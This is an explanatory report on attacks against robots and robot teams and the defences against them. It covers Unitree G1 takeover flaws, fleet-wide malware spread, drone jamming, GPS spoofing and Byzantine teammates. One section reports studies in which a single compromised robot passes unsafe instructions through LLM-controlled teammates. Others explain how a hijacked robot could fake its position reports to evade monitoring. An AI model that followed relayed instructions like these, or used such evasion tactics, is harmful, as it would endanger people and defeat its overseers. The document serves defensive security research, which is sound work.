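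Other short-range links have flaws too. At a conference in Hamburg in December 2025, researchers from the security firm Darknavy explained how they had taken control of a Unitree G1 through the radio link to its handheld remote. According to heise's conference report, *39C3*, Unitree responded that it can close this flaw only in the next generation of hardware. The researchers estimated that Unitree had already sold more than 50,000 G1s. Darknavy also took control of a four-legged robot from another maker, Deep Robotics, in an hour, according to Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*.

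### The 2026 disclosure and its fixes

On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, a report on a new way to take over a G1 from Bluetooth range. Laflamme also tested whether one hijacked G1 could pass the attack to another. The test involved two robots in one room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

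The larger claims are extrapolations from that test. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) says the report shows that the attack could pass from each G1 to the next indefinitely. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) considers a chain reaction hard to rule out in a warehouse or on a campus with dozens of G1s, but acknowledges that its real reach is unclear.

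Unitree responded much better this time. One weakness was in its cloud service, which gave out a robot's secret key without checking that the requester owned the robot. The company added this check in July, before Laflamme published, and paid at least $5,000 in rewards. The check blocks the exact attack Laflamme demonstrated, but an attacker who already has a robot's key could still get past it.

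The flaws in the robot itself took longer to fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists G1 EDU software up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), this version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it by early December. The Hacker News could not confirm whether the flaws affect other Unitree models.

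Unitree could stop an outbreak more easily with the attack disclosed in 2026 than with the one disclosed in 2025. The robots affected in 2025 all had the same built-in encryption keys, so an infected robot could attack the next one without outside help, and Unitree would have had to update every robot. In 2026, the attacker needed a separate key for each robot, and the demonstrated attack got it from Unitree's cloud. Unitree could therefore block the attack on its own servers, even for owners who never installed an update.

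### A hijacked robot as a spy

Attackers can also use a hijacked robot against people. Laflamme warns that someone could use a G1 to record people or could disable its collision detection, which would make the robot, at about 40 kilograms, dangerous to anyone nearby. A hijacked robot could also mislead its own team.

A 2025 Alias Robotics study of the G1 concluded that attackers could use the robot for espionage and cyber attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. The study found that the robot sent data to servers in China without notifying its owner. In one case study, an AI agent running on the robot surveyed the maker's cloud service and prepared to attack it.

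Alias Robotics sells security for robots, so it benefits when customers worry about such attacks. The study also provides little independent support for the Bluetooth findings, because Mayoral-Vilches worked with Makris and Finisterre, who had disclosed the flaw. The study's findings about the data the robot sends are easier to check independently, because another laboratory could record a G1's network traffic.

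### How fast malware could spread

In each published demonstration, one robot infected one other robot, so there is little evidence of what would happen in a large group. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers can help.

Suppose 50 robots are scattered at random across a warehouse of 10,000 square metres, and an infected robot can attack others within 10 metres. The density n is 0.005 robots per square metre. With a range of r metres, the average number of other robots in range is

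πr²n = 3.14 × 10² × 0.005 ≈ 1.6.

If all the robots are parked, malware can spread only through chains of robots, each in range of the next. In random layouts like this one, a large connected group appears only when each robot has an average of about 4.5 others in range. When the average is 1.6, about one robot in five has no others in range, and an outbreak usually stops after a few infections.

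This result depends heavily on the range. The average is 4.5 at 17 metres and 6.3 at 20 metres. Bluetooth can reach that far across an open hall, so malware could spread through most of a parked fleet if nothing blocked the signal.

Movement brings separate groups into contact. If robots move at a relative speed v of 1 metre per second, each one sweeps a strip 2r metres wide and meets new robots at a rate of

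2rvn = 2 × 10 × 1 × 0.005 = 0.1 per second.

That is one every ten seconds. If every meeting between an infected and a healthy robot led to an infection, the number of infected robots would initially grow by about 10% per second. The time for an outbreak to grow from one infected robot to I out of N would be

t = ln[I(N − 1)/(N − I)] / 0.1.

With N = 50, half the fleet would be infected after about 39 seconds, and all but one robot after about 78 seconds.

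Real spread would be much slower, partly because an attack takes time. A robot that drives straight through another's range is inside it for at most 20 seconds. If an infection takes 16 seconds, only 60% of meetings last long enough. If one in ten of the attacks in those meetings works, the infection rate falls from 0.1 to 0.006 per second, and half the fleet is infected after about 11 minutes.

The calculation also assumes that:

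- all 50 robots have the same flaw and are switched on
- shelves and walls do not block the signal
- the robots mix at random, whereas real warehouse robots often repeat the same routes and meet the same neighbours
- nobody notices the outbreak and turns the robots off.

The estimate is too low because it assumes that infected robots continue their normal work. Malware that controls a robot's movement can make the robot search for victims, then stop beside them or follow them until the infection is complete. A single infected robot walking at 1 metre per second covers 20 square metres of new ground every second, so it could come within range of every parked robot in the warehouse in just over 8 minutes if it never covered the same ground twice.

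When robots share a cloud service, an attacker may not need one robot to carry malware to the others. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two Shark robot vacuums and found that a digital certificate from one could be used to control the other through the cloud. Over 24 hours, the researcher saw about 674,000 vacuums in one cloud region send the kind of reply linked to the command feature, though not all of them were necessarily vulnerable. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026. In the summary of a talk hosted by the CCC, the German hackers' association, Darknavy's researchers also report a cloud flaw that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Physical movement therefore helps an attacker most when the targets are offline or on separate networks.

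### Jamming from a moving platform

A jammer transmits noise on the victim's radio channel, so it doesn't need a software flaw to exploit. Its success depends mainly on how strong the noise is at the receiver compared with the real signal. An attacker can strengthen the noise at the receiver by using more power or by moving closer.

Suppose an operator at distance s controls a drone with transmitter power Pₛ, and the jammer has power Pⱼ. In open space, the two signals are equally strong at the drone when the jammer's distance from it is

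s × √(Pⱼ / Pₛ).

This example assumes that the link fails when the jamming signal is as strong as the operator's signal at the victim. If the operator is 500 metres away, a jammer with equal power can break the link from 500 metres too. A jammer with 1% of the power has to come within 50 metres. A small drone can therefore make up for a weak transmitter by flying closer to its victim, which also saves battery power.

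The victim's settings determine what it does next. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) lists hovering, returning home and landing as common reactions to a lost control link. A drone that hovers remains an easy target. One that returns home receives a stronger signal as it gets closer to its operator. Once it is 100 metres from the operator, the weak jammer has to be within 10 metres of the drone to keep blocking the link, where it is easier to see and more likely to collide with the drone. But returning home also ends the mission, which may be all the attacker wants.

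In *Game-Theoretic Analysis of an Aerial Jamming Attack on a UAV Communication Network* (2010), Sourabh Bhattacharya and Tamer Başar treated this kind of attack as a pursuit game. A jamming aircraft tries to get into position to cut the link between two drones, and the drones manoeuvre to maintain it. The drones can move away from the jammer or closer to each other, so the best move depends on the positions of all three aircraft.

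Groups of robots can also pass messages around a jammer, as in Sargeant's simulations, while a single drone with one operator has no alternative route. Sharifi and colleagues consider relays and backup links effective for fleets, but other defences suit small drones less well. Antenna arrays that cancel interference from one direction are too heavy for them, and increasing the transmitter's power drains the battery.

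Spread-spectrum methods are light enough for small drones. They spread the signal over a wider range of frequencies or switch frequencies rapidly, so a jammer has to spread its noise too. If this makes the noise 100 times less effective, the weak jammer in the first example has to come within 5 metres instead of 50. But some jammers can detect and follow the changes in frequency. Others transmit only when they detect the victim's signal. This makes them harder to detect and saves energy, which is especially useful on a small drone.

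Sharifi and colleagues found no standard test for comparing anti-jamming methods on small drones. Studies use different jammers and different measures of success, so a defence may look better in one paper only because it faced a weaker attack.

### What makers have to fix

Many known flaws in robots have no confirmed fix. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of robot flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., 127 of the 255 flaws specific to robots (49.8%) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the others may have undocumented fixes.

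One example is the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. In version 5.5.0 of its controller app, anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. INCIBE's notice on this flaw and two related ones lists no solution.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets legal duties for makers of most connected products sold in the EU. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw must warn the authorities within 24 hours and provide more information within 72 hours. It must then submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These rules also cover products that were already on the market.

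The reporting rules would not have applied to Laflamme's demonstration, even if it had happened after that date. Under the Act, a flaw is actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. A researcher infecting one test robot from another does not meet that definition.

From 11 December 2027, makers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must fix new ones without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. They also need a policy for handling reports from researchers such as Makris and Finisterre. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

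Products sold before that date are exempt from the repair rules unless someone substantially modifies them later. The exemption covers the G1s that Unitree has already sold in the EU, including those with the remote-control link flaw that the company cannot fix with an update. A maker that sells a robot with such a flaw after the deadline may have to withdraw or recall it.

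## Attacks through one member of a robot team

A hijacked robot can do more harm by staying in its team than by breaking down. Its teammates use its reports to decide where to go, which job to do next and how much room to leave, so false reports can disrupt the whole team's work. The worst case is a Byzantine robot, which may do anything, including sending different reports to different teammates. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors.

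Suppose three robots, one of them Byzantine, vote on where to search first. One honest robot votes for the left side and the other for the right, and the Byzantine robot tells each of them that it agrees. Each honest robot counts a two-to-one majority for its own choice, and they set off in different directions.

A Byzantine robot can cause the same confusion as a faulty computer, but it also takes up space and can move. It can stop in a narrow aisle, so that every teammate has to wait or go round. If it leaves its assigned route, its area goes unpatrolled, and it may enter a place where people are working. It can also drive into a teammate and disable both robots. Even its false messages have physical effects, because teammates that use its reported position to avoid collisions will swerve around an empty spot.

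Having a body also makes a Byzantine robot easier to catch than a remote computer, whose actions teammates can't check. Teammates with suitable sensors can check where a robot is if they come close enough.

### Taking every task and finishing none

Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Byzantine Threats in Multi-Robot Systems*, measured how much damage one robot can do with false messages. They assumed an attacker already had full control of the robot. They left out blocking and collisions, which they considered easier for monitoring systems to detect.

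The group defined each team's goals, such as keeping a safe distance or covering enough of a map, and measured the margin by which the team met them, much as RSFuzz does. A fuzzing tool then dropped or altered the Byzantine robot's messages and kept the changes that reduced the margin.

In one of the simulated teams, a central computer gave each new destination to the nearest idle robot. The Byzantine robot reported that it was idle and close to every destination, so it received all the tasks and completed none. Deng and colleagues also simulated a robot that did nothing, which separates the effect of the false reports from the loss of one worker. The table shows how much longer the mission took than with an honest team:

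| Team size | Navigation, idle robot | Navigation, false reports | Exploration, idle robot | Exploration, false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 robots | 26.1% | Never finished | 18.2% | 55.5% |
| 4 robots | 23.0% | Never finished | 12.9% | 36.4% |
| 5 robots | 11.5% | Never finished | 4.2% | 30.8% |

The team mapping an unknown area could still finish because its central computer offered several places at once and each robot could hold only one. In a version without a central computer, the robots bid for one place at a time. The Byzantine robot outbid the others every time, and the team never completed the map.

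When the Byzantine robot sent a false map that marked empty floor as occupied, the central computer merged it into the shared map. The shared map's accuracy fell almost to zero, and the computer could no longer plan routes. The bidding robots navigated by their own maps and finished exploring, but they could not combine the results at the end. In another team, robots merged their maps only after they met and confirmed that the maps overlapped. This check kept out crude fakes, but the attack succeeded when the Byzantine robot sent a mostly correct map with false details about distant areas, which its teammates were unlikely to have explored.

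A fifth team of 10 to 20 small robots relayed an order to form a line. A Byzantine robot could change the order before passing it on, but even an idle robot distorted the line because its neighbours positioned themselves relative to it.

Deng and colleagues repeated some of these attacks with three real TurtleBot3 robots in a 2.5 by 5 metre maze. The results largely matched the simulations. The navigating team reached none of its destinations, and the centrally controlled explorers took 27.7% longer. This is good evidence that the attacks work outside a simulator, although the team was very small and a server did most of the robots' computing.

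None of these teams had a defence. The navigating team would probably have kept working if the central computer had given any task not finished by a deadline to another robot, since the Byzantine robot could then only have delayed each task.

### One drone's false position, another drone's crash

A robot can also mislead its team without being hijacked if an attacker feeds its sensors false signals. SwarmFuzz, a testing tool first published in 2023, searches for cases in which one drone receives a false GPS position and another crashes. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* presents an improved version from June 2026.

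In one simulated delivery, five drones had to pass an obstacle while staying in formation. The attacker shifted one drone's GPS position, causing it to move away from its neighbour. The neighbour followed to stay in formation and crashed into the obstacle. The drone with the false position flew on undamaged, so an investigator who examined only the wreck would miss the drone that was attacked.

The false signal has to last the right length of time. If it is too short, the second drone still passes the obstacle on its usual side, and if it is too long, on the other side. The duration that causes a crash lies in between, and the newer tool finds it by repeatedly halving the range. Suppose the drone passes on the left with no false signal and on the right with a signal of 16 seconds. The tool tries 8 seconds, and if the drone still passes on the left, it tries 12. After five tries, the range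 has narrowed to half a second.

The older tool used a model of how strongly each drone influences the others to choose which drone to deceive. It then adjusted the timing by following the slope of the distance to the obstacle. This worked on the Vicsek algorithm, which gives priority to formation, but found nothing on the Olfati-Saber algorithm, which gives priority to avoiding collisions. The newer tool worked on both. The table shows the share of 100 missions in which each tool found a successful attack:

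| Tool and algorithm | GPS shift | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool, Vicsek | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| Older tool, Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| Newer tool, Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Newer tool, Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Newer tool, Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Newer tool, Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

The tools could simulate each mission many times before choosing an attack, so these percentages are not the chance that a single attempt works. A mission counts as vulnerable if a drone other than the deceived one crashes or stops making progress. No mission had a collision without an attack.

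Many defences for single drones ignore shifts in position of up to 10 metres, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary GPS error. The false signal lasted about 8 seconds on average in the successful attacks on Vicsek and just over 1 second in those on Olfati-Saber. In one Olfati-Saber crash, a drone tried to follow the deceived drone but got stuck between an obstacle and its neighbours, and another drone flew into it.

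Larger swarms were more vulnerable, as in the tests with an outside attack drone. The set-up partly explains this, because every swarm started within the same 50-metre range and 15 drones had less room than five.

Encrypting the swarm's messages wouldn't prevent the attack, because the deceived drone sends its false position in a genuine message. Methods that make the members agree on what each one reported don't help either, because they all received the same false position and already agree.

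All the evidence comes from simulation. The researchers changed the GPS readings in software instead of transmitting a signal, and left out wind and other disturbances. The attacker also knew the algorithm, the route and the obstacle's location. The simulated drones relied on GPS alone to avoid collisions, so a distance sensor might have prevented many of the crashes.

### Steering a robot with a few false reports

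SwarmFuzz keeps the false position shifted by the same amount for the whole attack. Yeke, Pant and colleagues showed that a few well-timed false reports can be enough in *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (2025). Their tool, Raven, falsifies one robot's position to affect another. It can herd the second robot into a chosen area, freeze it in place, delay it, or make it hit an obstacle or a third robot.

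The false reports can come from a hijacked team member, from false GPS signals or from an outsider who imitates the member's broadcasts. Outsiders can imitate many drones in the United States. Since March 2024, these drones have had to broadcast their identity and position through Remote ID, which neither encrypts the messages nor verifies the sender.

Raven keeps the false positions plausible by limiting how far they can jump:

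change in position ≤ maximum speed × time between reports.

The limit is 2.5 metres for a robot that can travel at 5 metres per second and reports every half second. Raven simulates the whole team, measures how close the victim comes to the attacker's goal, and changes the timing and size of the false reports until it finds an attack that works.

Yeke and colleagues tested two avoidance algorithms. ORCA recalculates each robot's velocity at every step from the positions and velocities of the others, while GLAS uses a neural network. With five false reports, Raven found a successful attack in all 50 runs on ORCA and 49 of 50 on GLAS. It found the remaining one, a herding attack, after more runs. Five reports chosen at random never herded or delayed a robot and caused a collision in 10% of runs.

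The group then looked for the smallest number of reports needed to achieve each goal. On ORCA, one was enough for every goal. On GLAS, one report could cause a collision, but herding, freezing or delaying a robot took three. Yeke and colleagues think ORCA is more vulnerable because its velocities can change abruptly, while GLAS's change more smoothly. Planning an attack took less than 6 seconds on ORCA but between 2 and 15 minutes on GLAS, which may be too slow for an attacker who must react during a mission.

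The attacks also had to happen at the right moment. One report was meant to freeze a robot beside an obstacle 6 seconds into the mission. It still worked when sent one or two seconds early, but not when sent one or two seconds late, because the robots had already passed the obstacle. The attacker needed about five reports when the two robots were next to each other and about ten when other robots were between them.

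False reports this small are hard to distinguish from noise. In a simulated delay attack that used 20 such reports, two standard statistical detectors raised no alarms at their normal settings. At a more sensitive setting, the better detector caught 89% of the false readings but also flagged 19% of the genuine ones, enough false alarms that an operator would soon stop paying attention to it.

In a physical test, three Crazyflie drones flew around an obstacle in a room 6 metres square while motion-capture cameras tracked them. One drone sent false reports that made another take the longer way round. The group describes this as a demonstration and gives no success rate over repeated flights. The high success rates therefore apply only to simulations in which the attacker knew the algorithm and every robot's start and destination.

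Raven also assumes that the robots have no cameras to check each other's positions. To support this assumption, Yeke and colleagues examined 32,190 public flight logs from the PX4 autopilot and found that only 0.8% came from drones with vision sensors. These logs come from users of one open-source program, so they may be weak evidence about commercial drones.

The proposed defences include smoothing sudden changes in reported positions and verifying the sender of each message. Verification would stop an outsider from imitating a member, but not a hijacked member from sending false reports under its own name.

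### Reporting one route and driving another

In many warehouses, a central computer plans every robot's route and tracks progress using the positions the robots report. A hijacked robot can keep reporting the positions on its assigned route while it drives somewhere else, such as an area closed off because a person is working there. All the reports match the plan as long as the robot doesn't collide with its teammates or get in their way. Wardega, Tron and Li described this "plan-deviation attack" in 2019.

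Their defence was to make the robots watch one another. The central computer plans routes so that robots come within sight of each other at known times, and each robot reports which robots it has seen and where. If robot A should see robot B at a crossing at 10:05 and does not, or sees B in another aisle at 10:03, the mismatch shows that something is wrong. The robots already have sensors for avoiding collisions, so this may need no new hardware.

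The longer the time between sightings, the farther a robot can stray. Suppose a robot has a top speed of 1 metre per second, and teammates expect to see it at one point and then, 20 seconds later, at another point 12 metres away. It can travel 20 metres in that time, so it can secretly visit any spot whose distances from the two points add up to 20 metres or less. These spots form an ellipse that, at its widest, extends √(10² − 6²) = 8 metres to either side of the direct route. The robot can't reach a closed area 9 metres to the side, but protecting one 7 metres from the route's midpoint requires an extra sighting. *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning* (2024) combines planned sightings with this kind of reachability analysis.

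The 2019 method could guarantee that the team would detect one hijacked robot, but only if suitable routes existed. *HoLA Robots* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) reports that it also required too much computation for large teams and did not extend to several hijacked robots. The newer paper's method starts with ordinary, efficient routes and limits how far ahead the robots know them. A hijacked robot that knows everyone's route for the next ten minutes can work out when nobody will be looking, but if it knows only the next few steps, a teammate might turn a corner and see it.

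The central computer therefore announces as much of the plan as it can while ensuring that any forbidden detour could be discovered. It checks this by working out where the other robots could go after the announced steps and whether any of them might see the hijacked robot. In the worst case, it can announce only one step at a time. In tests on a warehouse benchmark, checking a scenario with 100 robots took no more than 2 minutes on a single processor core.

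Wardega and colleagues prove that this deters "stealthy" attackers, which leave their route only if they are certain that nobody will notice. An attacker that accepts some risk could still try, and might reach the closed area before anyone stopped it. The proof also covers several hijacked robots, but only if they can't coordinate. Two hijacked robots working together might confirm each other's false positions, although the honest robots might still see one of them in the wrong place.

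Even when nobody attacks, short announcements make robots more dependent on the network. If the network fails, a robot that has only its next step has to stop, but it could continue if it had its next 20 steps.

### Teams that plan in ordinary language

False information can also spread through the large language models that some robot teams use to plan and communicate. A robot may refuse an unsafe request from a stranger but accept the same request when a teammate passes it on as a progress report or a warning.

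In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues tested this kind of attack on simulated four-legged robots in May 2026. The attacker could talk to only one robot, which then influenced the others. The robots patrolled separate zones of a warehouse, worked in a hospital where they had to protect patients' privacy, or escorted hazardous cargo. All three scenarios used GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2, and the warehouse tests also used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

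The group recorded 832 unsafe events, such as a robot leaving its zone. Messages forwarded by other robots triggered 61.5% of them, and the first robot triggered the rest directly. In 44.2% of the events, the influence had passed through at least three steps, and in 10.3% it had passed through at least five.

The study's three main scores are easy to misread:

- "Obedience" is the share of accepted instructions that the first robot carried out. It reached 1.00 in one case, but this doesn't mean that the robot accepted every instruction.
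- "Infectiousness" measures how far unsafe behaviour spread to the other robots and gives more weight to indirect spread. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.90 and is not the share of robots affected.
- "Stealthiness" is the share of all messages that the robots sent to each other. Two messages from the attacker and eight between robots give a score of 0.8, even if anyone reading the log would notice the attack at once.

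Good behaviour by a single robot did not guarantee a safe team. GPT-5.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo both got perfect scores in a separate test of whether one robot would resist unsafe requests, but their infectiousness in the warehouse was still 0.62 and 0.69, respectively.

### Who gets to decide

*When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, an August 2026 study by mostly the same researchers, compared three ways of organising such a team. In the first, the robots talk directly to each other. In the second, a central planner proposes a plan, which the robots discuss among themselves. In the third, the robots report only to the central planner, which makes the decisions. The study also added an inside attacker.

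The second and third designs were tested on the same task, in which six ground robots and three drones patrolled a warehouse. The table shows the average number of violations, with at most one per robot. The inside attacker's own robot isn't counted, which leaves a maximum of eight. All the robots' instructions included safety rules.

| Model | Outside attacker, robots discuss | Outside attacker, planner decides | Inside attacker, robots discuss | Inside attacker, planner decides |
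|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8.8 of 9 | 1.4 of 9 | 6.0 of 8 | 4.6 of 8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 of 9 | 1.8 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0.6 of 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.8 of 9 | 0.6 of 9 | 3.6 of 8 | 0.8 of 8 |

Giving the planner the final decision greatly reduced the harm from outside attackers but helped less consistently against inside attackers. The planner is also a single point of failure, and the study did not test what happens when an attacker controls it.

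Teams whose robots only talked to each other did badly in many cases, but their tasks differed from those of the other teams, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the design. The task also affected the results in the other teams. In the design where robots discuss the plan, an outside attacker caused far fewer violations (between 2 and 4.4 out of a possible 12) when robots had to inspect an item before handing it over.

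Removing the safety rules made most attacks more effective. For GPT-4o with a deciding planner, violations caused by the inside attacker rose from 0.6 to 6 out of 8. The rules are therefore useful, but they mostly help a robot judge what it is asked to do and don't help it tell whether a teammate's report is true.

The researchers also tested a filter that checks each message against local evidence, such as a robot's own inspection, before another robot or the planner uses it. The filter passes on unsupported messages with a warning that the claim is unconfirmed. In tests with Qwen3, it reduced the average violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%. The reduction was smallest for an inside attacker in the air-and-ground patrol, from 66.7% to 54.2%. These figures come from only three runs per setting, and the attackers had not adapted to the filter.

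Both studies report only simulation results. Several of the models are old, but the researchers chose GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3 because Unitree's Go2 robots have used models from those families. A newer model might be better at flagging suspicious reports, but it would still need a way to check them, especially when they describe a place that only the sender can see.

### Teammates trained to betray

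An attacker may be able to train one robot as a "traitor" instead of designing false messages. In cooperative reinforcement learning, robots learn by trial and error to increase a shared score, as in the team that learned to hide its leader. The attacker can keep the other robots' learned behaviour fixed and reward the traitor for lowering that score. For example, if the team earns 10 points for each delivery, the traitor loses 10 points.

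Raven searches for a short list of false reports that suits one mission. A traitor instead learns a general rule for responding to its teammates' actions, so its attack is closed-loop. It might learn that standing in a certain doorway delays everyone, or that moving toward one delivery point makes the others avoid that point. Neither trick involves a false message, so encryption and message checks would not stop them.

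The traitor needs many practice runs with copies of its teammates, which in practice requires an accurate simulator and access to the teammates' software. Its attack may stop working if the owner retrains the team. A hijacked robot that claims every task, as in the experiments by Deng and colleagues, needs no training, but its behaviour is much easier to recognise.

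## Finding and containing a hostile team member

A team can limit the harm from a Byzantine member by outvoting its false reports, by checking its behaviour and switching it off, or by verifying who sends each message and ignoring robots that lie. All three methods depend on hostile robots being a minority, and none works against a robot that was never in the team.

### Outvoting false reports

Many teams coordinate by repeated averaging. Each robot holds a number, such as a heading or a time to turn back, and shares it with its neighbours. It then replaces its number with an average of its own and theirs. After enough rounds all the robots hold the same number, a state engineers call consensus. A hostile robot that keeps sending the same number can gradually pull the whole team to it.

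The standard protection is an algorithm called W-MSR (Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), as Lee and Panagou (2024) explain in *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions*. The designer first chooses F, the largest number of hostile neighbours that any robot should be able to tolerate. In each round, a robot looks at the values received from its neighbours and discards the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own.

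Suppose F = 1 and a robot at 5 receives 4, 5, 6 and 100. It discards 100 and 4, and its new value is

(5 + 5 + 6) / 3 ≈ 5.3.

Without the filter, the robot's new value would be (5 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 100) / 5 = 24. The filter also discards a genuine value, 4, because the filtering rule does not identify which extreme value is false.

A hostile robot can get a less extreme number past the filter, but the new average will still be within the range of the honest robots' numbers. If a false high value survives, the receiving robot must have discarded F values at least as high. At most F − 1 of those came from other hostile neighbours, so at least one came from an honest robot, and the false value is no higher than that robot's number.

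However, too much filtering can prevent agreement. If a single link joins two groups, the robots at its ends may discard the only value that arrives from the other side, and the groups settle on different numbers. A robot can discard up to 2F values, so it needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group to be sure that one outside value gets through. The communication network must be "(2F+1)-robust", which means that for any two separate groups, at least one contains a robot with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside that group. Lee and Panagou study teams that follow leaders, where the requirement is stricter because every group of followers must contain such a robot.

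### Staying connected on the move

A simple test for the stricter condition starts by marking the leaders. It then marks every robot that has at least 2F + 1 marked neighbours, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The network passes if every robot ends up marked.

An engineer could run this test once on an office network, but robots gain and lose links as they move, so a team that passes in an open hall may fail in a corridor. Suppose robots with a radio range of 6 metres drive in single file behind their leaders. With F = 1, each follower needs three marked robots within range ahead of it, so the robots must be less than 2 metres apart. With F = 2, it needs five, and the spacing falls below 1.2 metres. A file of 12 robots can then stretch to about 22 metres with F = 1 or 13 metres with F = 2, so it can't spread out along a tunnel or leave a member at each junction.

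Lee and Panagou turn the marking test into a smooth measure of how well connected the team is. Their controller changes each robot's planned motion as little as possible while keeping this measure above a minimum. The robots don't have to hold a fixed formation, so they can rearrange to fit through a narrow space. Lee and Panagou tested the method in simulations and on real robots.

A hostile member could still weaken the network by driving out of range. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that an earlier flocking algorithm with this kind of protection assumed compromised robots would lie but still move as agreed.

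Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, list further problems with W-MSR. The designer has to choose F before knowing how many robots are hostile, and the protection is lost if F is too low. A higher F requires each robot to have more neighbours, at least 11 to tolerate five hostile robots. The filter can also discard true reports. If only one robot has seen a missing person, its neighbours reject its report as an outlier. At least F + 1 honest robots must make the same observation before the team's estimate changes. Finally, the method only suits decisions that robots can make by averaging.

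### Checking a robot's log and switching it off

A robot can still drive into a shelf after the others outvote it, so Gandhi and colleagues designed RoboRebound to stop the robot itself. They had examined 34 published methods for coordinating robots and found that hijacked robots could mislead the others in every one.

In an ordinary computer network, engineers often protect a program by running copies on several computers and accepting the majority's answer. This works poorly for robots because an attacker who captures one may control every copy on board, and copies on other robots would depend on patchy radio links that are too slow for steering. Gandhi and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker guarantee, called "bounded-time interaction", that a misbehaving robot always stops within a known time. This may be enough to keep the team safe because a robot has a limited speed and needs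 time to reach anything it could damage.

Each robot carries two extra chips with fixed programs. The sensor chip sits between the sensors and the main computer. The motor chip sits between the main computer and both the motors and the radio, and can put the robot into a safe mode. The attacker may reprogram the main computer but is assumed to have no time to resolder the hardware. The chips cost about €3 each, and their programs have 106 and 145 lines of code, short enough for people to check thoroughly.

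The checking procedure works as follows:

1. The main computer keeps a log of its sensor readings, motor commands and radio messages. As this data passes through the two chips, each chip folds it into a running cryptographic fingerprint. Changing or omitting any entry in the log would give a different fingerprint.
2. Every few seconds, the robot sends the latest part of its log to several nearby robots, along with fingerprints that the chips have authenticated.
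3. Each of these auditors feeds the recorded inputs into its own copy of the control program. It checks that the program produces the recorded commands and messages, and that the log matches the fingerprints.
4. If everything matches, the auditor sends back a token that is valid for a limited time. If not, it simply ignores the request.
5. The motor chip switches to safe mode unless it holds valid tokens from at least f + 1 different robots, where f is the largest number of hijacked robots the team is built to withstand.

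If no more than f robots are hijacked, at least one of the f + 1 tokens must come from an honest auditor, so hijacked robots cannot approve each other's misbehaviour. A robot that refuses audits or drives out of radio range also runs out of tokens and stops, so its teammates don't have to chase it or agree that it is guilty.

### How far a robot can get before it stops

RoboRebound guarantees that a robot stops within one token lifetime of its first wrong action. The lifetime has to be longer than the interval between audits, which was 4 seconds in most of the tests. With a lifetime of 5 seconds, the distance a robot can cover is

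reach = speed × delay.

With a 5-second lifetime, a robot moving at 1 metre per second could travel 5 metres. Warehouse robots at the online grocer Ocado can move at 8 metres per second, so one could travel 40 metres, far enough to hit many other robots. If it then braked at 4 metres per second squared, it would need another 8 metres to stop. Limiting it to 5 metres before braking would require a lifetime of about 0.6 seconds. The team would then need audits several times a second, and the audits already account for most of the motor chip's work.

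That work is modest at the tested rate. Gandhi and colleagues calculated a worst-case load of 17% on the motor chip and 6% on the sensor chip with f = 3 and ten other robots in range. In simulations with 25 robots, each log grew by about 0.8 kilobytes per second, and robots could delete the parts that had passed an audit. The audits used more radio capacity than the team's own messages but stayed well within the channel's limit. In larger teams of up to 324 robots, the overhead per robot levelled off because each robot dealt only with those in range.

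The group measured the chips' speed on real hardware but tested the complete system only in simulation. In the example attack, 25 robots headed for a shared destination, and an attacker hijacked one of them after 15 seconds. The hijacked robot imitated its teammates and reported false positions that made the way ahead seem occupied. Without RoboRebound, the honest robots were still holding back from the destination when the run ended at 150 seconds. With it, the hijacked robot failed its audits, its tokens expired, and the others arrived in roughly the same positions as in a run without an attack. No honest robot went into safe mode in any of the experiments.

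The group offers this single attack as an illustration. The stronger evidence is the argument that an attacker can't forge a log or a token, but it has conditions. The control program must always give the same output for the same input, so it can't make random choices. Cameras and laser scanners produce too much data for such small chips. Hostile robots might also surround an honest one to keep it from getting tokens, although its radio would usually reach past them.

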